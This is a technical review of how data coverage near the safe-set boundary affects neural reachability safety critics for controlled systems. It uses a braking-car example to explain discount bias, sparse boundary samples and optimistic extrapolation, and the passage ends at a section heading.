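# State coverage near the safe-set boundary when training reachability safety critics

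## What a safety critic learns and what its boundary decides

A reachability safety critic is a neural network that estimates whether a robot, vehicle or other controlled system can still avoid failure from a given state. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, updating the network based on the outcomes of an agent's actions, usually in a simulator. The critic outputs one number for each state, positive if the system can still avoid failure and negative if it cannot. The states where this number crosses zero form the boundary of the safe set. The critic's usefulness depends mostly on placing that boundary correctly, but training data are often thinnest there. Coverage is the density of training states in a region of the state space, and poor coverage near the boundary can cause the critic to misplace it.

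The underlying theory is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a controller can keep a system safe. Classical methods solve the problem on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Neural networks don't need a grid, and Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used them to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

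### Failure, margin and value

The failure set contains every state that the designer finds unacceptable, such as a collision or a fall. Fisac (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes it from the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. A car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed is already in the unsafe set, although it has not yet crashed.

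A margin function ℓ(s) measures how far state s is from failure now. It is positive outside the failure set, zero at its edge and negative inside; designers usually take the signed distance to the set. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system meets along its whole future trajectory when the controller does as well as possible:

V(s) = max over controls of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

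Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, show why the sign is enough to settle safety. If V(s) is at least zero, some control keeps the system out of the failure set forever; if V(s) is negative, no control does. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore make up the largest safe set there is. (Some authors reverse the signs. Here positive always means safe.)

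A braking car makes a convenient running example. The car heads straight for a wall at distance d, between 0 and 50 m, and speed v, between 0 and 20 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s². Failure means driving into the wall, so ℓ = d. From speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, and the smallest margin it meets under full braking is whatever distance then remains:

V(d, v) = d − v²/10

A negative value shows how many metres too short the road is, provided that d continues below zero past the face of the wall.

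The boundary, where V = 0, is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s and 40 m away at 20 m/s. The constraint edge, where ℓ = 0 and failure occurs, is at the wall at every speed, so the two meet only when the car is stationary. About 27% of the combinations of distance and speed in the example lie between them. These states all have a positive margin and a negative value, so a distance sensor alone would not detect the problem. Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in a five-variable model of a car on a race track, where the safe region shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

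The boundary band is the set of states whose safety value lies within a chosen small distance of zero. If that distance is 1 m, the car's band is a 2 m wide strip along the curve d = v²/10 and takes up less than 4% of the state space.

### How a safety filter uses the critic

A safety filter is a runtime monitor that lets another controller perform the task and intervenes only when safety is at stake. It uses the trained critic and a fallback policy, which is learned along with the critic and tries to keep the system out of failure. In the simplest version, which Wang and colleagues call least restrictive, the task controller acts freely while V is positive, and the fallback policy takes over when V falls to zero. Many designers set the threshold somewhat higher, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) lets the user choose any non-negative value.

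A filter can also test a proposed action before the system takes it. As *FAITH* (2026) points out, a critic that evaluates only states needs a model of the dynamics to do this. Many methods therefore train a state–action critic Q(s, a), whose value is the smallest future margin if the system takes action a now and the best actions afterwards. The safety value of a state is then the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions. *CrossSafe* (2026) calls this kind of state–action critic an "HJ safety critic".

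With this kind of filter, errors of the same size can be harmless or disastrous depending on where they occur. Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where the true value is 35 m, and the critic outputs 25 m. The error doesn't change the filter's decision, because both values are far above zero. Now suppose the critic's zero crossing at that speed is at 8 m instead of 10 m. The filter does not intervene until 8 m, and although the fallback policy then brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The states between 8 and 10 m are false-safe states, where the critic's value is positive but failure follows. If the crossing were misplaced by 2 m in the other direction, the car would only brake early.

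Filters also repeatedly bring systems back to the boundary. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that switching filters intervene only near the boundary, so a task policy trained without regard to safety can keep pushing against it, which produces jerky corrections. A filter may therefore use the critic mostly in states where the critic is least accurate, even if the critic is accurate on average over all states.

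### The recursion, and why it needs a discount

The definition of V refers to an entire future, which no single training example contains. Dynamic programming reduces it to one step. The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

Temporal-difference learning turns this equation into a training rule. The algorithm draws a past transition from a store called the replay buffer. It then evaluates the right-hand side and moves the network's value for s a small step towards the result. Bootstrapping means that this training target uses the network's own estimate at the next state, so an error there passes into the value at s. Exploration means deliberately varying the agent's behaviour so that it reaches states its current policy would not visit.

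The recursion in this form has too many solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, note that any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it. A critic that outputs −100 m for every state of the car would fit the equation, because the minimum of any margin and −100 is −100. If the car is parked 5 m from the wall, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, and every number up to 5 is a solution.

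A grid solver avoids these false solutions by starting from V = ℓ and working backwards in time. A neural network starts from random weights and has no such protection. What temporal-difference learning needs is a contraction: an update that brings any two candidate value functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such an update has exactly one solution, and repeated application leads to it from any starting point. Hence the discounted safety Bellman equation of Fisac and colleagues:

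V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. The first term ties each state's value to its measured margin, which removes the false solutions. For the parked car, only 5 m now fits. The constant −100 also fails. With γ = 0.99, a state 20 m from the wall gets a target of 0.2 − 99 = −98.8, and further updates keep raising it.

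The contraction factor is γ, so guaranteed convergence means accepting either a less accurate solution at lower γ or slower convergence as γ approaches 1. Updating all states exactly and at once halves the error in about 69 rounds at γ = 0.99, but takes about 6,900 at γ = 0.9999. For this reason, *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes stability and accuracy as coupled in this equation. The usual compromise is to start with a lower γ and raise it towards 1 during training.

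### The discount's optimistic bias

The discounted equation has a different solution from the original one, and it errs by overestimating safety. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts; otherwise it continues, with the same chance of ending at each later step. The smallest margin over a shortened episode cannot be lower than the smallest margin over the full one, so the discounted value, which averages these minima, cannot be lower either.

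For the car under full braking, the margin never rises, and the discounted value is exactly this average. Where margins can rise again, the discounted value is at least as high as the average, because the equation takes the minimum of an expected value instead of the expected value of a minimum. In both cases, substituting the true V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γV(s). This is at least V(s) because V never exceeds ℓ, and further updates cannot lower it. On the true boundary, where V = 0, the discounted value is therefore at least (1 − γ)ℓ(s), which is positive except where the boundary touches the constraint edge.

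The size of the effect depends on how many steps separate the present from the moment of closest approach. For a car that updates its controls ten times a second, the exact solution of the discounted equation, with no network and no missing data, crosses zero at these distances from the wall:

| Discount factor γ | Zero crossing at 10 m/s (true boundary: 10 m) | Zero crossing at 20 m/s (true boundary: 40 m) |
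|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.24 m | 13.79 m |
| 0.99 | 9.31 m | 34.96 m |
| 0.999 | 9.93 m | 39.45 m |
| 0.9999 | 9.99 m | 39.94 m |

These values of γ are realistic. Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the discounted baseline they trained for humanoid robots, and Hsu and colleagues used 0.9999 in one of their experiments on a related problem. With γ = 0.99 and a filter that intervenes only at the shifted crossing, a car that starts at 10 m/s hits the wall at 2.6 m/s, and one that starts at 20 m/s hits it at 7.1 m/s.

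A common summary score, intersection over union (IoU), would barely reflect this. IoU is the volume that two sets share divided by the volume of their union, and it equals 1 when they coincide. Over the car's whole state space, the safe set at γ = 0.99 has an IoU of about 0.97 with the true safe set.

The error from discounting makes unsafe states near the boundary look safe, as poor coverage does, but more data will not remove it. It shrinks as γ rises and grows with the time left before the closest approach, and in a small problem one can compute it without training a critic. A fair test of coverage therefore compares the critic with the exact solution at the same γ. If the two agree but both differ from the true boundary, the discount caused the error.

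The bias depends on the formulation. The earlier discounted value of Akametalu and colleagues also lies above the true value. They tested it on a system much like the braking car, a point mass that must stay within position and speed limits, and found that a smaller discount rate gave a closer fit. They also derived a higher threshold that makes the estimated safe set conservative, given an upper limit on the time to closest approach. Hsu and colleagues treat reach-avoid problems, in which the system must also arrive at a target. There the discounted solution never overstates the set of states from which the system can succeed, and they note that the safety-only equation lacks this guarantee. Their trained networks still overstated the set, producing false successes, which are predicted successes that ended in failure under the learned policy. The false-success rate was 6.6% for a simulated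 car that could turn sharply and 20% for a lunar lander. The discount cannot have caused these errors, because it biases the estimate toward a smaller set.

In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply each future margin by a positive factor that decays with time, so a negative margin stays negative however late it occurs. They prove the result for reaching a target and describe the avoidance case as analogous. Over an infinite horizon, however, positive margins fade to zero, so all safe states receive the value zero. The critic then can't show which safe states are close to the boundary, which is a serious problem for a filter that needs some warning.

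### Critics trained on transitions and equation-based solvers

There are two ways to fit a neural network to the safety value: reinforcement learning and equation-based solvers such as DeepReach, which train the network to satisfy the continuous-time reachability equation directly. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, the solver repeatedly picks random points in state space and time, computes how badly the network violates the equation at each, and reduces the violation. This requires a formula for the dynamics, but no agent has to visit the points.

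The difference matters for coverage because a solver for the braking car can evaluate any state directly, such as 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. A critic trained on transitions learns about that state only if a trajectory passes through or near it, or if someone starts the simulator there. Solvers can also work without the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) presents a neural method that works backwards over a bounded horizon, so it converges without a γ below 1 and avoids the bias in the table.

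Wang and colleagues recommend equation-based solvers when the equations of motion are available and the state has many dimensions, and reinforcement learning when the system is accessible only as a black box. Much of the measured evidence on sampling near the boundary comes from equation-based solvers. That evidence is much more relevant to how accurately a network can represent the boundary once it has training points there than to how an agent without the equations of motion would get those points.

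## Why training data thin out at the boundary

A critic trained on transitions needs examples from both sides of the boundary to place its zero crossing, and it usually gets few. The band around the boundary is a small part of the state space, cautious controllers avoid it, episodes stop soon after the system crosses it, and only near-optimal control can keep the system there for long. The band's small size affects every method that picks training states at random, including equation-based solvers. The other three causes arise only when the data come from trajectories.

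### The band is thin, and extra dimensions spread its samples out

In the braking example, the states with V within 0.5 m of zero fill about 1.9% of the domain, so about 19,000 of a million uniformly drawn states land in that band. This is plenty for a system with two variables, because dividing the band into 20 slices, each 1 m/s wide, still leaves nearly a thousand samples in every slice.

As variables are added, the same number of samples covers less of the boundary, even if the band's share of the volume stays at 1.9%. Suppose the stopping distance also depends on the road's slope, the tyres' grip and the car's load. If each variable has 20 distinguishable levels, the critic has to learn where the boundary lies for 160,000 combinations of speed, slope, grip and load. The 19,000 samples can cover at most one in eight of them. With ten state variables there would be 512 billion combinations.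 A network doesn't need a sample from every combination because it interpolates, but interpolation works only where the boundary moves smoothly from one combination to the next.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove how fast the need for samples grows in a related problem. Their task is to reconstruct the set of states that a system can occupy at time T, given the endpoints of sampled trajectories. To get every part of the set right to within a distance r, the number of samples must grow as

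(e^(LT) / r)^n

where n is the number of state variables and L limits how fast the dynamics can pull neighbouring states apart. Up to logarithmic factors, this many samples is enough, and no estimator that uses independent samples can do better in the worst case. Halving r therefore multiplies the samples by 4 with two variables and by about 1,000 with ten. In experiments on a simulated robot arm, a method that sought out informative starting states needed fewer samples, but the need still grew with dimension in the same way. The theorem concerns sets reached forwards in time, so it does not give a sample size for a safety critic. The difficulty of covering a region at a fixed spacing is common to both problems.

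In some systems, the band's share of the volume also shrinks to almost nothing. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a 40-variable benchmark in which one "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscribers", and the system must reach a small target around the origin. According to the paper, almost all uniform samples would lie far from the target. By the volume formula for a ball, the chance that one uniform sample lands inside the target is below one in a trillion. This probability is for the target itself, where the solver starts. As the solver works backwards in time, the set of states that can reach the target grows and its boundary moves outwards.

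### Careful controllers stay away from it

If a driver always brakes at half strength and stops 1 m from the wall, the car is 1 + v²/5 metres from the wall at speed v. Its safety value is then 1 + v²/10, which never falls below 1 m, so even a million such trips would add no states to the band.

A task policy that improves during training has the same effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will avoid terminal failure over the next several time steps. They point out that failures become rarer as the policy improves, so the training data can drift towards safe states and the critic can forget failure modes it had already learned. They give this as a reason for their design but do not measure the drift.

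An active safety filter thins the data near the boundary further. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), an agent that trains behind a filter is in effect working in a protected environment instead of the real one. This helps the task policy, which spends its training time in the safe areas where it will later operate, but a critic that learns from the same data loses its examples of failure.

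However, the filter does not always keep the system far from the boundary. As the previous section described, a task policy trained without regard to safety can trigger the filter repeatedly. The data then concentrate where the critic's value equals the filter's threshold, with very little beyond. If the critic places the boundary too far from the wall, the filter stops the car before it reaches the states that would reveal the mistake, so the mistake persists. If the critic places the boundary too close to the wall, the car gets past the filter and crashes, which provides the missing data. Training can therefore correct optimistic errors, but only through failures and only where the task policy happens to go.

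A replay buffer can contain many states near the safe-set boundary and still lack the actions that a state–action critic must evaluate there. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a bag-handling robot whose replay buffer is filled entirely by the safety policy. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic rarely learns what happens when the robot drags it along the table. A task policy will propose such actions after deployment, and the critic will have to evaluate them.

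### Failure cuts the record short

A car 9.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a safety value of −0.5 m. It hits the wall in about 1.6 s under full braking, and in less than a second if it coasts. At ten records a second, it produces at most 16 unsafe states before impact. Any car in the example's domain that can't stop in time hits the wall within 4 s, so one episode yields at most about 40 unsafe states, while a parked car can produce safe states for the whole episode.

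Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call such doomed states irrecoverable. Their critic adds up discounted rewards instead of tracking the smallest margin, but its training data have the same shortage. Training episodes end when the system enters the failure set, so the safety agent gets no data from inside that set. To compensate, the researchers add a separate loss term that pulls the critic's output for failure states towards a known negative value.

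Early termination can also make the remaining data less informative. The value of −0.5 m applies only if the simulator keeps measuring the margin past the face of the wall. A simulator that stops at contact records only the margin at the last step. The car arrives at 2.2 m/s and moves at most 0.22 m in a 0.1 s step, so that margin is between 0 and −0.22 m. The training targets for slightly unsafe states therefore cluster just below zero, where a small error can flip the sign.

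Resets after a crash can also make near-failure data hard to gather. *Safety with Agency* (2025) reports this problem with the racing simulator it used, which returns the car to a standstill at the nearest point of the reference path. In the braking example, a stationary car is safe at any distance from the wall, so with the same reset every crash would be followed by low-speed states that are of little use for locating the boundary.

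### Only near-optimal control can follow it

A car that is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s is exactly on the boundary. Full braking keeps its safety value at zero until it stops, and anything less lowers it. If the car brakes at random, anywhere from not at all to fully, it uses half its braking power on average and loses about 0.5 m of safety value in the first tenth of a second, which is enough to leave the band. A car braking at a constant rate needs at least 95% of full power to stay in the band until it stops.

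Random exploration crosses the boundary without following it, so each crossing gives the critic only one or two states in the band around the boundary, at roughly one speed. The safety value drops at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so a faster car leaves fewer samples in the band. At 20 m/s and half braking, the value drops by a metre per step, and the car can cross the whole band between two consecutive records. Each crossing therefore yields the least data at high speed, where the car needs the most warning.

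In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) also observe that, for a racing car with eight state variables, trajectories that barely avoid leaving the track are informative but rare under uniform sampling. Producing them requires controls that satisfy a strict optimality condition at every moment. They train an equation-based solver on known dynamics, so they can calculate these trajectories. An agent that learns only from transitions needs a good fallback policy before it can produce them, and it is still learning that policy from the same data.

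### Why an error costs more here than elsewhere

If the critic's error never exceeds ε, the critic can get the sign wrong only where the true value lies within ε of zero. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) states this for a policy that uses a reachability critic to decide which states and actions to admit. When positive values mean safe, the policy can wrongly admit them only where the exact value lies between −ε and 0.

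The misjudged strip is about ε/|∇V| wide, where the gradient ∇V is the rate at which the safety value V changes across the state space. In the braking example, V changes by 1 m for every metre of distance, so an error of 0.5 m shifts the crossing by 0.5 m. At 10 m/s, the same error shifts the crossing in speed by only 0.25 m/s, because each extra metre per second lowers V by 2 m. Where V is nearly flat around zero, the same error makes the misjudged strip much wider, which is why training targets that bunch just below zero are a problem.

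With an optimistic error of 0.5 m at 10 m/s, the critic accepts a state 9.5 m from the wall. Even if the fallback policy brakes fully from that moment, the car hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. The impact speed is √(10ε), where ε is the error in metres, so the same error gives the same impact speed at any higher initial speed. An error of 0.1 m still causes an impact at 1 m/s, and halving the impact speed requires cutting the error to a quarter.

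A squared loss averaged over the training states hardly registers such errors. Compare two critics for the car, each tested on uniformly drawn states:

- One is wrong by 0.5 m throughout the band and exact everywhere else. Its mean squared error is about 0.005 m².
- The other is too optimistic by 0.1 m everywhere. Its mean squared error is 0.01 m².

The loss is lower for the critic that is exact outside the band, although this critic allows impacts at more than twice the speed if its errors are optimistic. If only 0.1% of visited states lie in the band, which is plausible for a careful driver, its mean squared error drops to 0.00025 m² even though its output is the same.

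Temporal-difference training can make the error even harder to detect, because it compares the critic with its own estimate at the next state. If the car brakes fully from 9.5 m and the critic outputs zero instead of −0.5 m all the way to the wall, each estimate matches the next, apart from the small effect of the discount. The error shows up only in the transition that records the impact, which is one of about 16.

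Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, measured how much the choice of loss matters by itself. The network in his experiment learned safety values for a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with labels from a grid solver at 200,000 states for each obstacle map. He compared the ordinary mean squared error with a version that multiplies each squared error by

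1 + 1000 · exp(−10V²)

The weighting gives a state on the boundary about a thousand times the usual weight and barely affects states more than a metre away. IoU rose from 0.92 to 0.94, and unsafe states misclassified as safe fell from 2.0% to 1.6% of all states. In simulated navigation, the planner using the weighted version consistently matched or outperformed the planner using the unweighted one.

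The gain is modest, and it came under ideal conditions, because the grid supplied correct labels everywhere, including on both sides of the boundary. A critic trained on transitions may have no examples near the boundary to weight. Weighting also treats both directions of error alike, as Derajić notes, so it does not make the predicted safe set conservative.

### Why reward maximization forgives these mistakes

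Ordinary reinforcement learning also has boundaries, where the best action changes from one to another, and mistakes near them are common too. They usually cost little, since the two actions are almost equally good there. Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, works this out for problems such as stock ordering and queue admission. A policy tessellation is the division of the state space into regions that each have one best action. Let Δ(s) be the gap in long-run reward between the best action and the runner-up. With two actions, the total loss of a policy is

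loss = 1/(1 − γ) × average over visited states of [ Δ(s) where the policy errs, 0 elsewhere ]

Here γ is the discount factor for future rewards. If the policy errs only where Δ is below ε, each mistake reduces the return by less than ε, and the total loss is smaller still if the system seldom visits such states.

Mistakes near a decision boundary can have little effect on reward, as Pokou's experiments on seven inventory problems show. A classifier that gave extra weight to states near the decision boundaries chose the wrong action least often, in 0.8% of states, but an unweighted neural classifier lost the least value.

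For a safety critic, a small gap in value can separate success from failure. A car 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s stops at the face of the wall if it brakes at once, but hits it at 3.2 m/s if it first coasts for another tenth of a second. The two choices differ by 1 m of safety value, in a domain where the values run from −40 m to 50 m. After that delay, no later action can bring the car back into the safe set.

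This contrast depends on where the designer draws the failure set. If it includes a 0.5 m buffer in front of the wall, an optimistic error of 0.5 m uses up the buffer and the car stops just short of the wall. But the car must then keep this extra distance everywhere, even where the critic is accurate. The buffer must also be at least as large as the critic's worst error near the boundary, which is hard to know without data from there.

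### When uniform sampling is enough

Evaluations rarely break down visit density or critic error by |V|, which a direct test of the argument would need. Lee and colleagues state that their solver's errors are largest near the zero level set, and they chose a loss that emphasises the largest errors for that reason, but they don't report error as a function of value. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) comes close. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, it reports a separate collision rate for supposedly safe states within 0.5 m of an obstacle, but this groups states by margin rather than by safety value.

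Comparisons between systems give only a rough idea of the effect of dimension. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, and Lee and colleagues both trained equation-based solvers on uniformly drawn points. The scores below are IoU between the predicted safe set and the states that the learned controller actually kept safe:

| System | State variables | Park and Tu | Lee and colleagues, best learning rate |
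|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 (3 in Lee and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Publisher–subscriber | 40 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

Accuracy does not fall steadily with dimension, and the two groups got opposite results on the 40-variable system. Much of the variation comes from the training procedure. Lee and colleagues' uniformly sampled solver scored 0.52 on that system when averaged over several learning rates, with a standard deviation of 0.48. On the drone, it converged to a false solution that classified nearly the whole state space as safe. A shortage of boundary samples cannot explain a failure that large, so a low score under uniform sampling is not by itself evidence of poor coverage.

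In low dimensions, ordinary sampling can work very well. Lee and colleagues' method reached an IoU of 0.996 on the drone, and only 0.06% of the states it classified as safe led to failure. They turned off their boundary sampling for this system and started rollouts from a mixture of uniformly drawn and previously visited states. With three variables, enough of those states fell near the boundary.

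Strong control authority, meaning the power to change the system's motion quickly, also makes coverage easier. If the car could brake at 50 m/s² instead of 5, it would need only 4 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the region between the constraint edge and the boundary would shrink from 27% of the domain to less than 3%. In the extreme case, where the controller sets the velocity directly, the boundary coincides with the constraint edge, whose position the designer already knows. Dallas and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling around the edge might work well for such a system, but that a system with complicated dynamics and limited control authority needs more deliberate sampling.

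Their racing car is one of the difficult systems. They compared their calculated trajectories with uniform boundary sampling and, because they could not compute an exact solution, scored both against a larger network trained for longer. With a two-layer network and 50,000 rounds of training, uniform sampling gave an IoU of 0.46, and the calculated trajectories gave 0.73. In a similar comparison with fewer samples, uniform sampling also produced a visibly over-optimistic safe set. With a third layer and 70,000 rounds, uniform sampling scored 0.72 and the calculated trajectories 0.75. The larger network and longer training therefore removed most of the difference for this solver, but an agent that learns from transitions cannot obtain the missing states by training longer on the same trajectories.

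## Why unvisited states come out looking safe

A critic assigns a value to every state, including states far from any training trajectory. Those values tend to be positive, partly because of the recursion and partly because of how neural networks extrapolate. An unsafe state missing from the data is therefore likely to become false-safe, and further training on the same data often doesn't correct the error.

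### Safe until a recorded failure shows otherwise

The margin ℓ is positive outside the failure set, and the recursion can push V below ℓ only by passing back a lower value from a later state. Negative values must therefore start in the failure set and propagate backwards one transition at a time. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) writes this process as a sequence of shrinking sets, starting with every state outside the failure set. Each round removes the states from which no action leads back into the current set.

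A learned version was tested on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer and must avoid a round obstacle. The share of unsafe states that the learned version counted as safe fell sharply over the rounds to 0.42%, while the share of safe states that it rejected stayed low throughout. The errors in an unfinished run are therefore mostly unsafe states counted as safe. Some training trajectories started near the obstacle, so the data contained the failures that the removals depend on.

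The braking example shows what happens without them. A car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s brakes fully, and a recorder stores its state every half second. Full braking is the car's best option, so the true value is −1 m in every row below. The updates start from the margin, use no discount and apply to all states at once.

| Distance and speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final value with one transition missing |
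|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m, 10 m/s | 9 | 4.63 | 1.5 | −0.38 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4.63 m, 7.5 m/s | 4.63 | 1.5 | −0.38 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 m, 5 m/s | 1.5 | −0.38 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| −0.38 m, 2.5 m/s | −0.38 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 m, 0 m/s | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column leaves out the transition that carries the car from 1.5 m into the wall. Without it, no recorded transition starts at 1.5 m, so that state keeps its initial value, and the two states before it settle at +1.5 m. The data still contain the failure, with its correct value, but no transition connects it to the states that lead there.

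A network has no separate entry for each state, so nearby trajectories can make up for a single lost transition unless they all lack it too, for example because the simulator ends every episode just before contact. A network's initial values also need not equal the margin, and its designers may choose to set them higher. Chen and colleagues set the last layer of their critic so that its initial output was above any margin the robot could have. Their reason is that a spuriously low value passes backwards through the recursion just as a real failure does, and can then sustain itself. Training lowers the output where the data contain failures, but nothing makes it negative where they contain none.

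### What the network fills in

Suppose that every recorded trajectory of the braking car stays at or below 6 m/s. At 6 m/s the true value is d − 3.6, and each extra metre per second lowers it by 1.2 m. If the network continues in a straight line from there, its output at 10 m/s is

d − 3.6 − 4 × 1.2 = d − 8.4

whereas the truth is d − 10. At 9 m from the wall the critic reports +0.6 m for a state whose true value is −1 m. A filter that waits for the critic's zero crossing, at 8.4 m, lets the car hit the wall at 4 m/s even under full braking. In this example the impact speed always equals the amount by which the car exceeds the fastest recorded speed, so a car that starts at 20 m/s hits the wall at 14 m/s. The critic's output does become correct once the car has slowed to 6 m/s, when it reads −1.6 m and the car can no longer stop.

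The error is optimistic because V curves downwards. Stopping distance grows faster than speed, so a linear extrapolation of V lies above it. V is also concave for any system with linear dynamics, a convex range of controls and a concave margin, such as a point mass that must stay within position and speed limits. This is because averaging two of the system's trajectories gives a third whose smallest margin is at least the average of theirs. V is not concave around an obstacle that the system can pass on either side, so linear extrapolation can err in either direction there.

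Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, extrapolate in nearly straight lines. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, and the stopping distance is quadratic. The paper also proves that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. The slope of that line depends on the training data and need not match the slope at the edge of the data, so d − 8.4 illustrates the effect but does not predict a particular network's output.

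Other activation functions need their own tests. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a single GELU unit, which is smoother, grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other, but a whole GELU network diverged on both sides.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a quite different pattern, in which predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. The constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a critic trained with squared error, this guess is the average training target. If the braking car's data cover all distances evenly at speeds up to 6 m/s, the average true value is 23.8 m. A critic that reverted fully to this constant would call a car safe at any speed, even right at the wall. The constant is high because safe states outnumber unsafe ones in the data, and enough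 recorded failures would lower it.

Critics can also train on transitions generated by a learned world model, which may mispredict failures that are missing from its own training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a steered car that must avoid two regions. The training data contained no entries into one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe position, so a critic trained on the prediction would never encounter the failure. The paper's method therefore treats highly uncertain predictions as failures.

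### How the maximum selects errors and bootstrapping spreads them

Because the recursion takes the maximum over actions, targets are optimistic even when the critic underestimates as often as it overestimates. Suppose the car is again at 9 m and 10 m/s, with a control step of 0.1 s. Full braking for one step leaves a safety value of −1 m, half braking −1.5 m and coasting −2 m. If no recorded car coasted there and the critic overestimates coasting by 2.5 m, its estimate is +0.5 m. This becomes the maximum, so the state before it gets a positive target. If the critic had underestimated coasting by 2.5 m, the maximum would have stayed at −1 m. With ten equally good actions and independent errors that average zero and are typically about 1 m in size, the maximum is about 1.5 m too high on average.

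Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. With γ = 0.99, 87% of an error remains after 14 steps back. The minimum in the safety recursion caps each estimate at the current margin, which limits the size of the error at recorded states. Ordinary reward learning has no such cap. But the margin is positive everywhere outside the failure set, so the cap can't make a wrongly positive estimate negative.

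The critic's mistake also affects the fallback policy, which learns to choose the action with the highest value, so in the example it would coast towards the wall. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this kind of mistake extrapolation error, and notes that the estimate for the next state may be arbitrarily bad when the data contain nothing near the chosen action.

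A measurement in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows how strongly maximising over actions selects unfamiliar ones. The recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the permitted limit in size, while the actions that the critics rated highest were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, outside the data. These critics estimated reward, however, and in a safety problem the extreme action is often the right one, as full braking is for the car. A high rating for an extreme action is therefore not by itself evidence of an error.

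Researchers who train reachability critics on fixed data face the same problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres. It reports that choosing the best value over all actions introduces an optimistic bias from actions outside the data, and it replaces that step with a weighted fit to the recorded actions. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) also restricts its updates to recorded actions.

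The restriction can make a critic too cautious. Tayal and colleagues point out that a critic that only averages over the recorded behaviour misses better actions and underestimates the safe set. Wang and Zhang compared their method with FISOR, an earlier offline method that uses discounted updates and a weighted fit to recorded actions. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.5% of the safe ones, while their method rejected 0.6%. Discounting alone would have biased FISOR towards classifying states as safe, so the fit to recorded actions is a more likely cause of the false rejections.

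### Values that satisfy the equation and are still wrong

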